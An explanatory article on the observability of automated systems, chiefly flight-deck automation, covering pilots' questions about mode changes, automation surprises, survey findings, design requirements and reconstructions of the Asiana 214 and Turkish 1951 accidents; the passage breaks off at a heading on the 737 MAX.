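# Observability of automated systems: whether supervisors can tell what the automation is doing and what it will do next

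## The supervisor's questions and what observability means

The observability of an automated system is how easily the person supervising it can work out, from the available information, what the automation is doing, what it will do next and why. The idea grew out of research on airline cockpits in the 1980s and 1990s, when computers took over much of the routine flying and experienced pilots began to report that their aircraft did things they had not expected. Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher at the University of Miami, drew attention to the questions pilots asked at such moments. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who began working together at Ohio State University, developed most of the theory. In this field, a supervisor is anyone who sets an automated system's goals, watches it and steps in when needed. This includes pilots, drivers, plant operators and now users of AI agents, which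 are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps.

### How pilots became supervisors

Airliners have had crude autopilots since the mid-1930s. As Wiener recounts in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (1993), the microprocessor transformed them in the late 1970s, and in 1982 Boeing introduced the 767, the first airliner with a "glass cockpit", in which computer screens replaced most of the dials. The 767 also had a flight management system, a computer that holds the planned route and can steer the aircraft along it.

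Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how a crew uses this computer. The pilots type in a series of targets that define the flight path, then switch on one function for the lateral path and another for the vertical path. The computer flies the whole sequence without further input. For quicker changes, such as an instruction from air traffic control to turn or level off, the pilots use a separate panel to dial in a single heading, altitude, speed or rate of climb and select a function to achieve it. Either way, instead of flying by hand, they give instructions, monitor the result and intervene when the plan changes or something goes wrong. Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, described the trade-off as less physical work but more planning, monitoring and choosing among alternatives.

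Researchers doubted this trade early on. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) wrote that engineers could already automate many flight-deck functions, and that the open question was whether they should. The best-known statement of the difficulty, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), came from work on industrial plants and argued that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. A designer who wants the fallible human out of the system automates what is easy to automate and leaves the operator with the rest. The operator must also watch for rare failures and take over when they occur, with skills that have faded from lack of practice. Supervisors also need another way to learn the state of the process, which manual operators learn by working the controls.

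### Modes and indirect mode changes

Much of a pilot's monitoring consists of tracking the automation's mode, a state in which it follows a particular set of rules and goals. A flight management system has many modes, and Sarter and Woods count at least five methods of changing altitude alone. A small display, the mode annunciator, shows abbreviations of a few letters for the active modes and those waiting to take over.

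Suppose the pilot of a Boeing 737-300 selects Vertical Speed mode and asks for a steep climb. The autopilot holds the chosen rate of climb by adjusting the nose. If the engines cannot sustain that rate, the aircraft slows down. Once the airspeed strays too far from its target range, the system switches itself to Level Change, a mode that uses the nose to control airspeed and lets the available thrust determine the rate of climb. The nose drops, the climb slows and a label on the panel changes, although nobody has touched anything. When Sarter and Woods asked pilots of this aircraft how the automation had surprised them, 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded, and this one came up most often.

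Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, call such an event an indirect mode change. The automation changes its own mode without a command immediately beforehand, because of its internal logic, sensor readings and interpretation of earlier inputs. Many of these changes are welcome, such as levelling off at a chosen altitude, which pilots rely on every flight. The switch to Level Change is sensible too, since it keeps the aircraft from flying too slowly. The event puzzles the pilot partly because nothing has malfunctioned.

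Psychologists had studied mode errors before, mostly in simple devices such as word processors, where a user gives a command that suits one mode while the program is in another. A word processor does nothing until the user acts, so the error has to begin with an action. But a flight management system keeps operating without new input, so a pilot can also make an error by doing nothing. In *Transition to Glass*, Wiener, Chute and Moses (1999) therefore include a pilot's failure to recognise a change made by the system as a mode error.

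### The questions and where they come from

In 1993 Sarter and Woods reported three questions that Wiener often described as the most common on the automated flight deck: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? They added a fourth question, how in the world the crew had got into that mode. This question matters because of indirect mode changes, since a crew that knows the present mode but not how it came about cannot tell whether the same thing will happen again after they correct it.

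By 1998 Woods and Sarter had a longer list of pilots' questions and complaints. Pilots also wanted to know how to stop the machine from doing something, and felt sure there was a way to make it do what they wanted but couldn't find it. They complained that they were interrupted when busy and that they missed changes unless they stared at the display.

Later writers differ on where Wiener first wrote down his questions. Sherry, Feary and colleagues, in *Autopilot Tutor*, date them to 1988, when he published a book chapter on cockpit automation. Woods and Sarter date them to 1989, the year of his NASA report *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. Sarter and Woods introduced them in 1993 with the words "As Earl Wiener likes to put it", so he may well have asked the questions in conversation as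 often as in print.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further in a 2024 article in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, crediting Wiener with the concept of observability itself, which they described as how smoothly supervisors can answer his questions. The credit is fair in substance, but there is no firm evidence that Wiener used the word in this sense. In 1993 he discussed the same need under the headings of feedback, "feedforward" (information about the system's future state) and "error-evident" displays, which make a wrong entry obvious. In his workshop paper on the high-technology cockpit, "observable" describes physical workload.

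Pilots have continued to ask these questions in later aircraft. In NPR's *Air safety on autopilot problems spur investigation* (2011), a pilot recalled setting up a descent, but the jet abruptly pitched up instead. Both pilots reached for the controls, asking what it was doing, why it had done that and what it was going to do next. NPR also reviewed nearly 2,500 NASA safety alerts from the previous decade and found dozens about systems that had not worked as pilots expected.

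The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, has a different set of questions that pilots should be able to answer at any time: what did I tell the aircraft to do, is it doing it, and what did I plan for it to do next? Asking them is good discipline, and a pilot can answer the first and third from memory. However, the questions start from the pilot's own instructions, and an indirect mode change is one the pilot didn't tell the aircraft to make. The second question can reveal the change, but the pilot has to answer Wiener's "why" question to explain it.

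### Observability and data availability

Woods and Sarter define observability as a technical term for "the cognitive work needed to extract meaning from available data". The less work, the higher the observability. They contrast it with data availability, the mere presence of information in some form in some location. (In control theory the same word has a separate, mathematical meaning, which concerns whether an engineer can reconstruct a system's internal state from its outputs.)

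A pilot's report to NASA, which Wiener reprints, shows that supervisors can misunderstand what the automation is doing even when a display names the active mode. An airliner approaching Atlanta was following the radio beam that lines aircraft up with the runway. The captain turned a knob to set a heading in case they had to abandon the landing, and without realising it pushed the knob in far enough to select a mode that held the present heading. The mode annunciator in front of both pilots changed from "LOC TRK" to "HDG HLD", but neither saw it. The steering bars on the main instrument stayed centred, just as they would have on the beam, and the drift was too small to notice at the map's 20-mile scale. The reporting pilot caught the problem when the aircraft failed to follow the glide path down. At that moment the controller called to say that they were drifting into the approach course for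 the parallel runway.

Wiener also watched a crew catch an error with almost no effort. On a Boeing 767 about to leave Atlanta for Miami, the captain had to enter a waypoint called TEPEE, near Tampa, but typed TEEPE, which is near Waco, Texas. The computer accepted the entry. Wiener called this sort of automation "dumb and dutiful" because it takes illogical input and tries to fly it. But the map display showed the route swinging to the west-southwest, and the crew saw at once that something was wrong. Some Boeing 737-300s of the period had the same keyboard unit without the map. Their crews could have read the same five letters on the unit's screen, but would have had to find the mistake some other way. The map made the error far more observable, even though the same data were available in both aircraft.

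Woods and Sarter's critical test of observability is whether the displays help people notice more than they were specifically looking for or expecting. The 767 case is close to this test, since nobody in the plane was looking for a spelling mistake. Woods and Sarter rate the mode annunciator very low by this standard. It helps a pilot who already suspects a change and goes to check.

By their definition, observability depends on the observer and the situation as well as the display. A label that an experienced pilot reads easily in cruise may be useless to the same pilot during a busy approach. A list of what the screens contain therefore measures data availability rather than observability.

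### Seeing, directing and disclosing

Some of the complaints on Woods and Sarter's longer list concern directability rather than observability. Directability is how easily a supervisor can change what the automation is doing without switching it off. A pilot who asks how to stop the machine may know what it is doing but lack an easy way to change it.

In a case Sarter and Woods collected, a crew was on final approach, with the automation following the runway's guidance beams, when air traffic control suddenly told them to hold their altitude and turn left by 90 degrees. The pilots knew which mode they were in and that they had to leave it. They tried the altitude-hold and heading modes, but neither would engage, so they eventually turned off all the automatic flight systems. Woods and Sarter argue that observability without directability leaves people not much better off, because they can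 see what is wrong with the machine's solution but can only respond by taking over completely. They may have to do so while the situation is deteriorating, without any help from the computer.

Transparency means disclosing the system's actions, reasons, predictions and uncertainty to the user. Designers use it in the hope of improving observability, but more disclosure does not guarantee more observability and can reduce it. Woods and Sarter warn against adding an indicator or alarm for each problem as it turns up, because the crew then has more data to sift through and a harder time finding the part that matters.

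### When automation surprises are likely

An automation surprise happens when automation does something its supervisor did not expect, or fails to do something the supervisor did expect. The misunderstanding usually starts well before the surprise. In one of Sarter and Woods's cases, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and nobody changed the cruise altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where its descent should have begun, it flew straight ahead, even though all the necessary functions were on. By the time the pilots worked out why, the airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. They started the descent themselves, and the computer then descended at an excessive 6,000 feet per minute to return to the planned path, which caused an alert at air traffic control.

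This crew learned of the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, as most crews do, according to Woods and Sarter. Pilots rarely notice it from the displays that show the automation's state, and by the time the aircraft behaves oddly, there may be little time left to recover.

Woods and Sarter conclude that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

- The automation acts on its own, without an immediately preceding command.
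- The user's mental model, meaning their understanding of how the automation works in different situations, has gaps.
- The automation gives weak feedback about its present activities and future behaviour.

The switch from Vertical Speed to Level Change can meet all three conditions. In the missed descent, the automation did not act, and the other two conditions seem to have been enough to cause trouble. The list is best read as a pattern that Woods and Sarter found across simulator sessions, surveys and incident reports, rather than a formula for calculating risk.

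Gaps in a mental model include knowledge that people have but cannot use in time. Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots abort a take-off in a simulator. Sixty-five percent did not realise that the autothrottle, the system that sets engine power, was controlling the thrust. Yet 15 percent of these pilots could describe the mode settings correctly in the debriefing. Training can fill in missing facts, but it helps less when people know the facts and fail to recall them when needed. Better feedback can help in both cases, because a pilot who sees a change happen does not need to have predicted it. Woods and Sarter therefore hold that improved feedback can offset growing complexity.

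### "Strong, silent" automation

Pilots and instructors described cockpit automation to Woods and Sarter as strong but sometimes silent, and difficult to direct when time was short. "Strong" refers to authority, the range of actions a system may take without approval, and "silent" refers to low observability. The combination is worse than either alone because the system can do a lot of harm before its supervisor notices and has a chance to object.

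Wiener, following the psychologist Donald Norman, gives the example of a Boeing 747 in which one engine gradually lost power. The automation compensated so well that the crew did not notice. Wiener sees two dangers in this. The crew may believe all is normal just when the automation is about to reach the limit of its control authority and they must step in. And if the automation fails, they take over with little idea of the condition that led to the failure.

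Woods and Sarter draw a general rule from such cases: designers who give a machine more autonomy and authority must also make it more observable, or automation surprises will follow. One reason is that a system with more authority goes longer between commands, so the supervisor's memory of the last instruction becomes a poorer guide to what is happening now. A wrong setting can also go unnoticed for longer. Sarter and Woods note that a flight management system can fly from take-off to landing on its programme, and a mistake made early may have no visible effect until late in the flight. Stronger automation can also absorb a larger disturbance before anyone notices it, so the supervisor takes over in a worse situation.

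A more capable system still needs a supervisor for flights that are not routine, though it may need less watching on those that are. The usual modern cautionary example is the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which crews fought a powerful automatic function that acted on false sensor data.

It is harder to establish how often low observability leads to accidents. Woods and Sarter write that most breakdowns between crew and automation have no significant consequences, largely because skilled pilots compensate, but that a small number have contributed significantly to near misses and accidents. Sherry and colleagues state that no one has cited automation surprises as the contributing factor in any incident or accident. That is hard to reconcile with the crashes Wiener and colleagues list, which were blamed on misuse or mismanagement of modes.

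The automated aircraft were not less safe overall. A simulator study that Wiener took part in compared crews in a traditional DC-9 with crews in the MD-88, a related aircraft with a glass cockpit, and found no significant difference in the severity of their errors. Figures from Boeing and Airbus showed fewer aircraft losses for glass cockpits than for conventional ones. Wiener and colleagues thought these figures were hard to interpret because the newer aircraft also had better engines and wings, and had flown in years when air traffic control, weather information and warning equipment were better.

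## Listing the questions a supervisor must be able to answer

Wiener's questions apply to any automated system. A designer also needs to know which of them go unanswered in a particular system, when, and what information would answer them. The system's operators are the obvious people to ask first, because they remember where it has surprised them, and asking them costs far less than a simulator study. Researchers have been asking airline pilots since the 1980s, so aviation gives a fair idea of how useful operators' reports are.

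### What pilots say in surveys

Later researchers borrowed from the questionnaire Wiener used in his study of Boeing 757 crews. He sent volunteers at two airlines the same 36 statements in 1986 and again a year later, and they rated each one on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". One statement was that in 757 automation "there are still things that happen that surprise me".

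Hutchins, Holder and Hayward (1999), in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, put 15 of these statements, some slightly reworded, to Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a different American airline. They distributed 2,909 forms and got back 562 usable ones. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), the statement about surprises averaged 3.37, slightly lower than among Wiener's pilots. The answers formed two loose clusters, one on each side of neutral. Pilots who agreed that they always knew the autopilot's mode tended to disagree that the automation still surprised them, and this was the strongest negative correlation between any two statements. That fits the idea that losing track of modes causes surprises, although pilots who simply felt at ease with the automation might have given the same pair of answers.

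The largest of these surveys is the *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998), by Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation. Airlines across the Asia-Pacific region passed 5,023 forms on to their pilots, and 1,268 replied. Sixty-one percent agreed that "With automation there are still some things that take me by surprise", and 31 percent that modes can change without adequate indication. Twenty-one percent worried that the automated systems might be doing something they didn't know about. Fifteen percent said there were modes they still did not understand, and 73 percent had at some time selected the wrong mode by accident. Yet only 10 percent thought that automation had gone too far, and only 9 percent that there were too many modes.

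Ten of the Bureau's statements came from Wiener, and the answers did not differ significantly from those he had received a decade earlier. The Bureau concluded that manufacturers and training departments had not adequately dealt with automation surprise in the meantime.

Among Hutchins and colleagues' respondents, the more hours pilots had flown in automated aircraft, the less they agreed that the automation surprised them, but total flying hours showed no such relationship. In the Australian survey, Airbus pilots reported surprises more often than Boeing pilots (68 against 55 percent among captains), and the Bureau notes that the Airbus pilots also had fewer hours on their current aircraft type. A survey that reaches mostly veterans therefore tends to understate the trouble newcomers have. Wiener and colleagues avoided this by recruiting 150 pilots who were moving to the 757 and giving them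 questionnaires on the first day of training, a few months after it and after about a year of flying. Ninety-nine completed all three.

### Asking about events

Agreement with a general statement does not show how often surprises happen or what the pilot would have needed to know. A pilot who is surprised every week may give the same answer as one who remembers a single surprise.

The Bureau also asked pilots to describe a specific event in which they had difficulty with modes, and 338 of them did. In 28 percent of the answers, the pilot had not known how the mode behaved or had found it hard to learn. Another 21 percent involved a mode change that the pilot had not commanded or had not noticed. Forty-four percent of the difficulties arose during descent and 27 percent during approach.

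These answers are much more useful to a designer because they identify specific problems. One pilot wrote of "Subtle changes from VNAV PATH to VNAV SPEED during descent", two labels that are hard to tell apart. VNAV is vertical navigation, the function that flies the computer's planned climb or descent. Another pilot was descending when air traffic control assigned a new heading. Selecting the heading also switched the vertical mode, a side effect that a pilot could not have learned from the control itself.

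Asking supervisors how many times they were confused over a fixed period gives a rough idea of how often it happens. *Automation Surprise*, an article on the aviation site Avi-Go, summarises a survey of 145 airline pilots by the researcher Joris Field. The pilots reported an average of two mode confusions a year each, and vertical navigation was the most common source. These figures depend on pilots' memories and on what they count as confusion, so it is safer to use them to compare functions than to treat them as true rates.

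In *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), Robert de Boer and Sidney Dekker used a field survey of airline pilots to compare two explanations of automation surprises. The first attributes them to the individual pilot's mental state, such as inattention or too much trust in the machine. The second treats them as part of sensemaking, in which people build an account of the situation from the cues available to them and revise it when something no longer fits. The survey data fitted the sensemaking explanation well. If they are right, an interviewer learns more by asking what the pilot could see and how it looked at the time than whether the pilot was paying attention.

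Incident databases contain events that pilots thought serious enough to report. The best known, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, takes voluntary, confidential reports. Hörhager (2025), in *Aircraft automation and human performance*, analysed 496 first-hand pilot reports made to it from 2017 to 2024. The problems included departures from assigned altitudes and routes, low or unstable approaches, terrain warnings and mistakes in programming the flight management system. Pilots described much the same kinds of problems in the 1990s. The study cannot show whether they have become rarer, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported.

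A report that Wiener and colleagues reprint shows which questions one crew could not answer in time. Their airliner was crossing the Atlantic when its autopilot changed from following the planned route to holding a heading. The heading marker happened to be set about 30 degrees to the right of the course, and by the time a pilot noticed, the aircraft was an estimated 25 to 30 miles off its route. The map was set to a 600-mile scale, on which an error of 20 miles is hardly visible. The crew found out what the aircraft was doing late and by chance, and the pilot, who had been busy training a colleague, still had "no idea" afterwards how the autopilot had got into heading mode.

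Written reports often omit such details, and a follow-up call can recover them. Orlady (1991), in *Advanced Cockpit Technology In the Real World*, describes how staff of NASA and its reporting system selected reports from pilots of automated aircraft and telephoned the pilots with a set of prepared questions, while keeping the reports anonymous. For observability, the useful things to ask are:

- What did you expect the automation to do, and why?
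- What did it do instead?
- What first made you notice, and how long had it been going on?
- What would you have needed to know, and by when, to avoid the problem?

The third question matters most because the answer shows whether the pilot noticed a change on the mode annunciator, the display designed to report it, or only when the nose dropped or a controller called.

### What operators do not report

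Surveys, interviews and incident reports only record misunderstandings that somebody noticed. Many probably never lead to a surprise, because the pilot may switch modes for unrelated reasons, or the wrong mode may keep the aircraft close to the intended path. The same misunderstanding could still cause trouble on the next flight.

The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes a report by Boeing researchers that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of mode changes, even though the annunciator marks each one with a temporary green box. In the surveys that the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation compared, an average of 11 percent of pilots said that they did not always know which mode was active. These figures measure different things, since a pilot can miss a change and still read the new mode a minute later. Even so, pilots' confidence that they know the mode seems a poor guide to whether they see it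 change. Sarter and Woods found out how many pilots misjudged the autothrottle during an aborted take-off by staging one in a simulator. A questionnaire would probably have missed most of these pilots.

Pilots also leave out things they did notice. The Bureau mentions that they may fear the consequences or think an error too minor to report. Pilots may also give the answer they think they ought to give. When Hutchins and colleagues asked whether pilots always consulted the mode annunciator, most leaned towards yes. Several admitted they did not, and wrote in the margin that they knew they should.

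Some answers may not come from personal experience. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, a follow-up to the survey by Hutchins and colleagues, reports interviews with pilots who were training for the Airbus A320 but had not yet flown it. Those who had never flown an automated aircraft raised the same sorts of concerns as those who had. The researchers listed beliefs the pilots seemed to share and used the list to predict whether the answers to each survey statement would form one cluster or two. Nine of the ten predictions they counted were right. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they already had the survey results and there were only two main patterns to choose from.

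Their explanation complicates the Bureau's conclusion. If pilots' answers hardly changed in ten years, the problem may have persisted, or pilots may have kept repeating beliefs about automation that are common in their profession. Both may be true, and surveys alone cannot distinguish between them. The researchers' advice was to "get out there and observe on the line", meaning on ordinary airline flights.

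The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) is a large review submitted to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The working group included regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots' representatives, and both Sarter and Woods were members. It analysed accidents, major incidents and reports to NASA, along with data from line operations safety audits, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on normal flights. It sorted its findings into categories such as mode selection errors, programming errors and inadequate understanding of the automation.

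Using several sources helps because each misses different things. Accident files contain the rare cases in which the other safeguards also failed. Voluntary reports contain what pilots noticed and were willing to write down. An observer can record mode changes that neither pilot mentions, as well as problems that the crew catches early and so rarely reports. If observers often record a problem that pilots seldom report, pilots are probably failing to notice it. However, observers cannot see what a silent pilot believes, and a crew may behave more carefully with a stranger in the cockpit.

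### Turning complaints into requirements

When a crew rightly complains that "the mode changes are too subtle", the designer still has to work out what the crew needs to know and when. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues offer a method for this in *Coactive Design* (2014). They developed it for robots that share a task with people, but it also suits other kinds of automation.

They start from the observation that dividing up a task does not make the two parties independent of each other. A flight computer may be able to fly a whole descent without help. The pilots still depend on it, because they have to tell air traffic control whether they can comply with an instruction, prepare the aircraft for landing and step in if the descent goes wrong. Johnson and colleagues call this interdependence, and they say that supporting it takes three things:

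- **Observability:** each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state, and what the other knows about the task and the surroundings.
- **Predictability:** each party can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan its own.
- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does.

Johnson and colleagues count predictability separately, whereas Dekker and Woods include it in observability. A designer has to provide for both either way.

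The method, called interdependence analysis, uses a table in which the analyst breaks the task into steps and lists the capacities each step requires, such as sensing, deciding or acting. For each capacity, the analyst gives a colour to each potential performer and each potential supporter. A performer is green if it can do the job alone, yellow if it can do the job alone but not with complete reliability, orange if it needs help and red if it cannot do the job. A supporter is green if its help could make the work more efficient, yellow if its help could make the work more reliable, orange if its help is essential and red if it cannot help.

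The colours show where one party has reason to rely on the other. At each of these places, the analyst asks who must observe what, who must predict what, and who must be able to direct whom, and the answers become design requirements.

An aircraft's computer, for example, would be yellow for the capacity to keep the aircraft on its planned descent path, because it does this well until a strong tailwind or a late instruction makes the path impossible to hold. The pilots can make it more reliable by extending the speed brakes, panels on the wings that add drag. To do so in time, they must observe that the aircraft is leaving the path, predict whether it will return, and be able to intervene without switching off all the automation.

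The same analysis applies to the information the computer needs. It needs air traffic control's instructions, but these arrive by voice over the radio, so a pilot has to enter them. In Sarter and Woods's case of the missed descent, nobody had updated the cruise altitude. A list of what pilots need to see would have omitted this step, because it was the computer that lacked information. A designer who includes it can ask whether the crew would notice a difference between the altitude in the plan and the altitude they are flying.

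An interdependence analysis depends on a complete list of steps, and an analyst working at a desk will miss some. Incident reports are a useful check because each one should correspond to a row of the table. If a report doesn't fit any row, the analyst has left out a step or a dependency.

### A worked example: descending with the flight management system

Descent is a good example because many of the reported difficulties occur there. Suppose a Boeing airliner with a map display is cruising with vertical navigation switched on, and its planned route includes a point that it must cross at a given altitude. The computer calculates a path down to that point, and the aircraft reduces thrust and begins to descend when it reaches the start of the path.

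While the aircraft follows the path, the annunciator shows "VNAV PTH", and the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to stay on the path. Sometimes the system changes to "VNAV SPD", in which it uses the nose to control airspeed and no longer holds the path. In either mode, the aircraft will not descend below the altitude the crew has dialled into the panel, even if the plan calls for a lower altitude.

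The following table applies the supervisor's questions to this descent. Its last column describes a typical cockpit of the 1990s.

| Question | Moment | Information needed | Present source |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will it start down? | Last minutes of the cruise | The starting point, and anything that would prevent the descent | A mark on the map; the crew must check the panel altitude and the computer's cruise altitude separately |
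| What is it doing now? | When the aircraft leaves the path | Whether the autopilot is holding the path or the airspeed | Two similar labels on the mode annunciator |
| Where will it level off? | After each new instruction from air traffic control | The next altitude, and whether the plan or the panel sets it | The computer's route page and the panel, which the crew must compare |
| Will it meet the altitude restriction? | From the instruction until the crossing point | The expected altitude at that point, early enough to act | The distance above or below the path, plus the crew's own calculation |
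| Why did it change mode? | Just after an indirect mode change | The condition or entry that triggered the change | None; the crew must infer it |
| How did it get into this mode? | When the crew finds a mode it did not choose | The latest mode changes and entries, in order | The crew's memory |
| How do I make it do something else? | After a late change of runway, speed or altitude | An entry that the computer will accept, and its side effects | The computer's keyboard, or simpler modes on the panel |

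The last column shows three kinds of gap. The displays don't show the causes or history of a mode change. The data for the level-off altitude are available, but pilots have to combine two sources and know which one takes priority. Boeing researchers quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation found that some pilots wrongly assume vertical navigation always takes its altitude targets from the plan. The label that distinguishes the two descent modes is in plain view, but pilots in the Australian survey found it easy to miss.

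Wiener and colleagues reprint a report that shows why the question about the altitude restriction needs a direct answer. With about 40 miles to go, a first officer entered the restriction in the computer and told the captain that they were high, which the captain acknowledged. The first officer turned to the landing data and company messages, then said again that they seemed high, and the captain extended the speed brakes. With about five miles left, the first officer realised that they could not meet the restriction. Both pilots had known for most of the descent that the aircraft was above its path. The first officer thought afterwards that the captain might have tried harder to descend if told that they would miss the restriction.

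Another report bears on the last row. On a pilot's first flight in a new type, air traffic control asked the crew to cross a point at 29,000 feet and continue down to 24,000. The pilot tried three times to enter the restriction, and then the captain tried, but the computer rejected it each time. Meanwhile, nobody had started the descent. The aircraft got below 29,000 feet only after the controller asked whether it could do so within 30 seconds, and it passed another aircraft with 1,500 to 2,000 feet of vertical separation. The crew needed to know why the computer was rejecting the entry, or to give up on it sooner and use a simpler mode. A better picture of the planned path would not have helped them much.

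Each row can now become a testable requirement. For the altitude restriction, it might read: "When the aircraft is going to miss the next restriction, the crew can tell without calculation and in time to correct it, even if one pilot is busy with other work." This wording specifies the moment and the workload, which a demand for "better mode awareness" would leave out. It also leaves designers free to compare solutions, such as a gauge, a message or a sound.

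A designer can rarely meet every requirement at once, and adding a display for each row would produce the clutter that Woods and Sarter warn about. It makes sense to start with the rows where a wrong belief could do serious harm before anything corrects it. The number of complaints is a weaker guide to which rows should come first, because pilots don't complain about misunderstandings they never notice.

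## Reconstructing accidents to see what the crew could not know

Accident investigations can uncover misunderstandings that operators never report. The flight data recorder preserves what the automation did, and the cockpit voice recorder preserves what the pilots said at the time. By comparing them, an analyst can often find when the crew's understanding of the automation became wrong, even if nobody on board noticed. The analyst then checks whether the displays gave the crew a fair chance of understanding it correctly.

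### The procedure

The analyst starts with the timeline in the official investigation report and picks out each command, mode change, alert and intervention. For each of these moments, the analyst writes three things side by side:

- **What the automation was doing**, including the rule it was following and the data it was using.
- **What the displays showed**, including the exact label and everything else that competed for attention.
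- **What the crew believed**, with the evidence for it.

The analyst then marks where the automation's behavior, the displays and the crew's beliefs differ. If the displays were wrong or didn't show the relevant information, the crew lacked that information. If the displays were right but the crew believed something else, they either didn't notice the information or didn't understand it. The analyst should find out which, because a more conspicuous signal helps only if the crew didn't notice. When a sensor has failed, the analyst also needs to note the aircraft's true state, since the automation and the displays may agree and both be wrong.

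The crew's beliefs are the hardest part of a reconstruction to fill in. The best evidence is what the pilots said and did at the time. "Failed to notice the mode" describes an omission rather than a belief. If the evidence doesn't show what the crew believed, it is better to leave that part blank than to guess.

Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reprints five questions that Barnhart and colleagues proposed in 1975 for use after any accident or incident. The first three are whether the pilot had the necessary information in a usable form and in time, evaluated it properly, and arrived at a true picture of the aircraft's state. The last two are whether the pilot chose the safest course and carried it out. Observability mainly concerns the first three, because a better display would probably not have helped a crew that understood the situation and chose badly.

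### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that stopped controlling speed

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777. The captain supervising him was on his first flight as an instructor, and a relief first officer was observing. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that guides an aircraft's descent to the runway was out of service.

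The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, could reconstruct the approach almost second by second because all three pilots survived and the recorders were intact. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) gives the main conclusions, and Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reprints long extracts from the full report.

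The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. He selected Flight Level Change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. But he had already set 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing, and the aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the automation began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Overriding the levers in this mode puts the 777's autothrottle into HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them and no longer controls airspeed.

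| Seconds before impact | Automation | Displays | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | Starts a climb towards 3,000 feet | "FLCH SPD" and "THR" on the mode annunciators | The pilot flying wants to go down faster; the instructor is probably attending to the flaps |
| 77 | Autothrottle stops moving the levers | "HOLD", with a green box around it for 10 seconds | Nobody notices the change; the pilot flying thinks the autothrottle will resume when he lets go |
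| 67 | Stays in HOLD because one flight director is still on | "HOLD" on both pilots' annunciators | Both pilots say later that they had switched both flight directors off first |
| 35 | Still not controlling speed; engines at idle | 137 knots, exactly the target speed; descending at 1,200 feet per minute | The crew continues the landing |
| 19 | No change | 122 knots; runway lights show the aircraft far too low | The instructor notices the low speed at about this time and suspects the autothrottle isn't working |
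| 11 | No change | 114 knots; a chime and a caution light | The instructor pushes the levers forward about four seconds later |

The flight directors in the third row are the guidance bars on each pilot's main display. If both had been off at the same time, with the autopilot disconnected, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode and held 137 knots. The instructor switched off the other pilot's flight director but left his own on.

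The displays matched the automation in every row, so the crew had the data they needed. The pilots misunderstood the autothrottle's logic, as most accounts say, but they also missed the label. The green box was on the display for ten seconds, while the pilots exchanged calls about the flight director and the target speed, set the new speed and reached for the flight director switches.

Seeing the label might not have been enough. The pilot flying told investigators that the autothrottle would maintain the selected speed as long as it was on, and would take over again after a manual override. The word "HOLD" does not contradict that belief. The autothrottle had also been in HOLD five minutes earlier without harm, because the autopilot was then controlling airspeed by raising and lowering the nose, as it normally does in Flight Level Change. After the pilot disconnected the autopilot, the same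 label meant that no automatic system was controlling airspeed.

The airspeed reading was also falsely reassuring for a few seconds. The aircraft was slowing down, and it passed through the target speed of 137 knots just as it reached 500 feet, the height at which the airline's pilots had to decide whether the approach was stable. At that moment, the reading would have been the same whether the autothrottle was holding the speed or doing nothing. The rate of descent and the idle engines could have shown which was the case.

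In *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, Cox, who led the operational side of the investigation, writes that the 777's autothrottle normally "wakes up" and engages itself as a safeguard when the aircraft gets too slow. It does not do so in HOLD mode, which is intended to let a pilot adjust thrust without the autothrottle resisting. According to Cox, Boeing's manual was unclear about this exception, and the simulator training demonstrated the wake-up feature without showing the exception. A separate low-speed alert, designed for cruise, sounded 11 seconds before impact, about the last moment when full thrust could have saved the aircraft.

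### Turkish Airlines 1951: a mode that did not fit the approach

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam in February 2009. A faulty radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, gave a false low reading, so the autothrottle cut the engines to idle, as it should just before touchdown. Meanwhile, the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the glide path. The mode annunciator displayed the autothrottle's mode, but the crew did not realize what that mode meant so far from the runway. They were slowing down for the landing anyway, so idle thrust did not look wrong at first.

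The two accidents have more in common than the labels "missed" and "misunderstood" modes suggest. Skraaning and Jamieson discuss an analysis by the aviation researcher Randall Mumaw that attributes both to the same two mechanisms: the automation worked as intended but in conditions it was not designed for, and it entered an unexpected or hidden mode. However, the autothrottle at Amsterdam was acting on false data, so comparing the two altimeters might have prevented that accident. No sensor check would have prevented the San Francisco accident, because nothing had malfunctioned.

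### The 737 MAX: many alerts and no diagnosis

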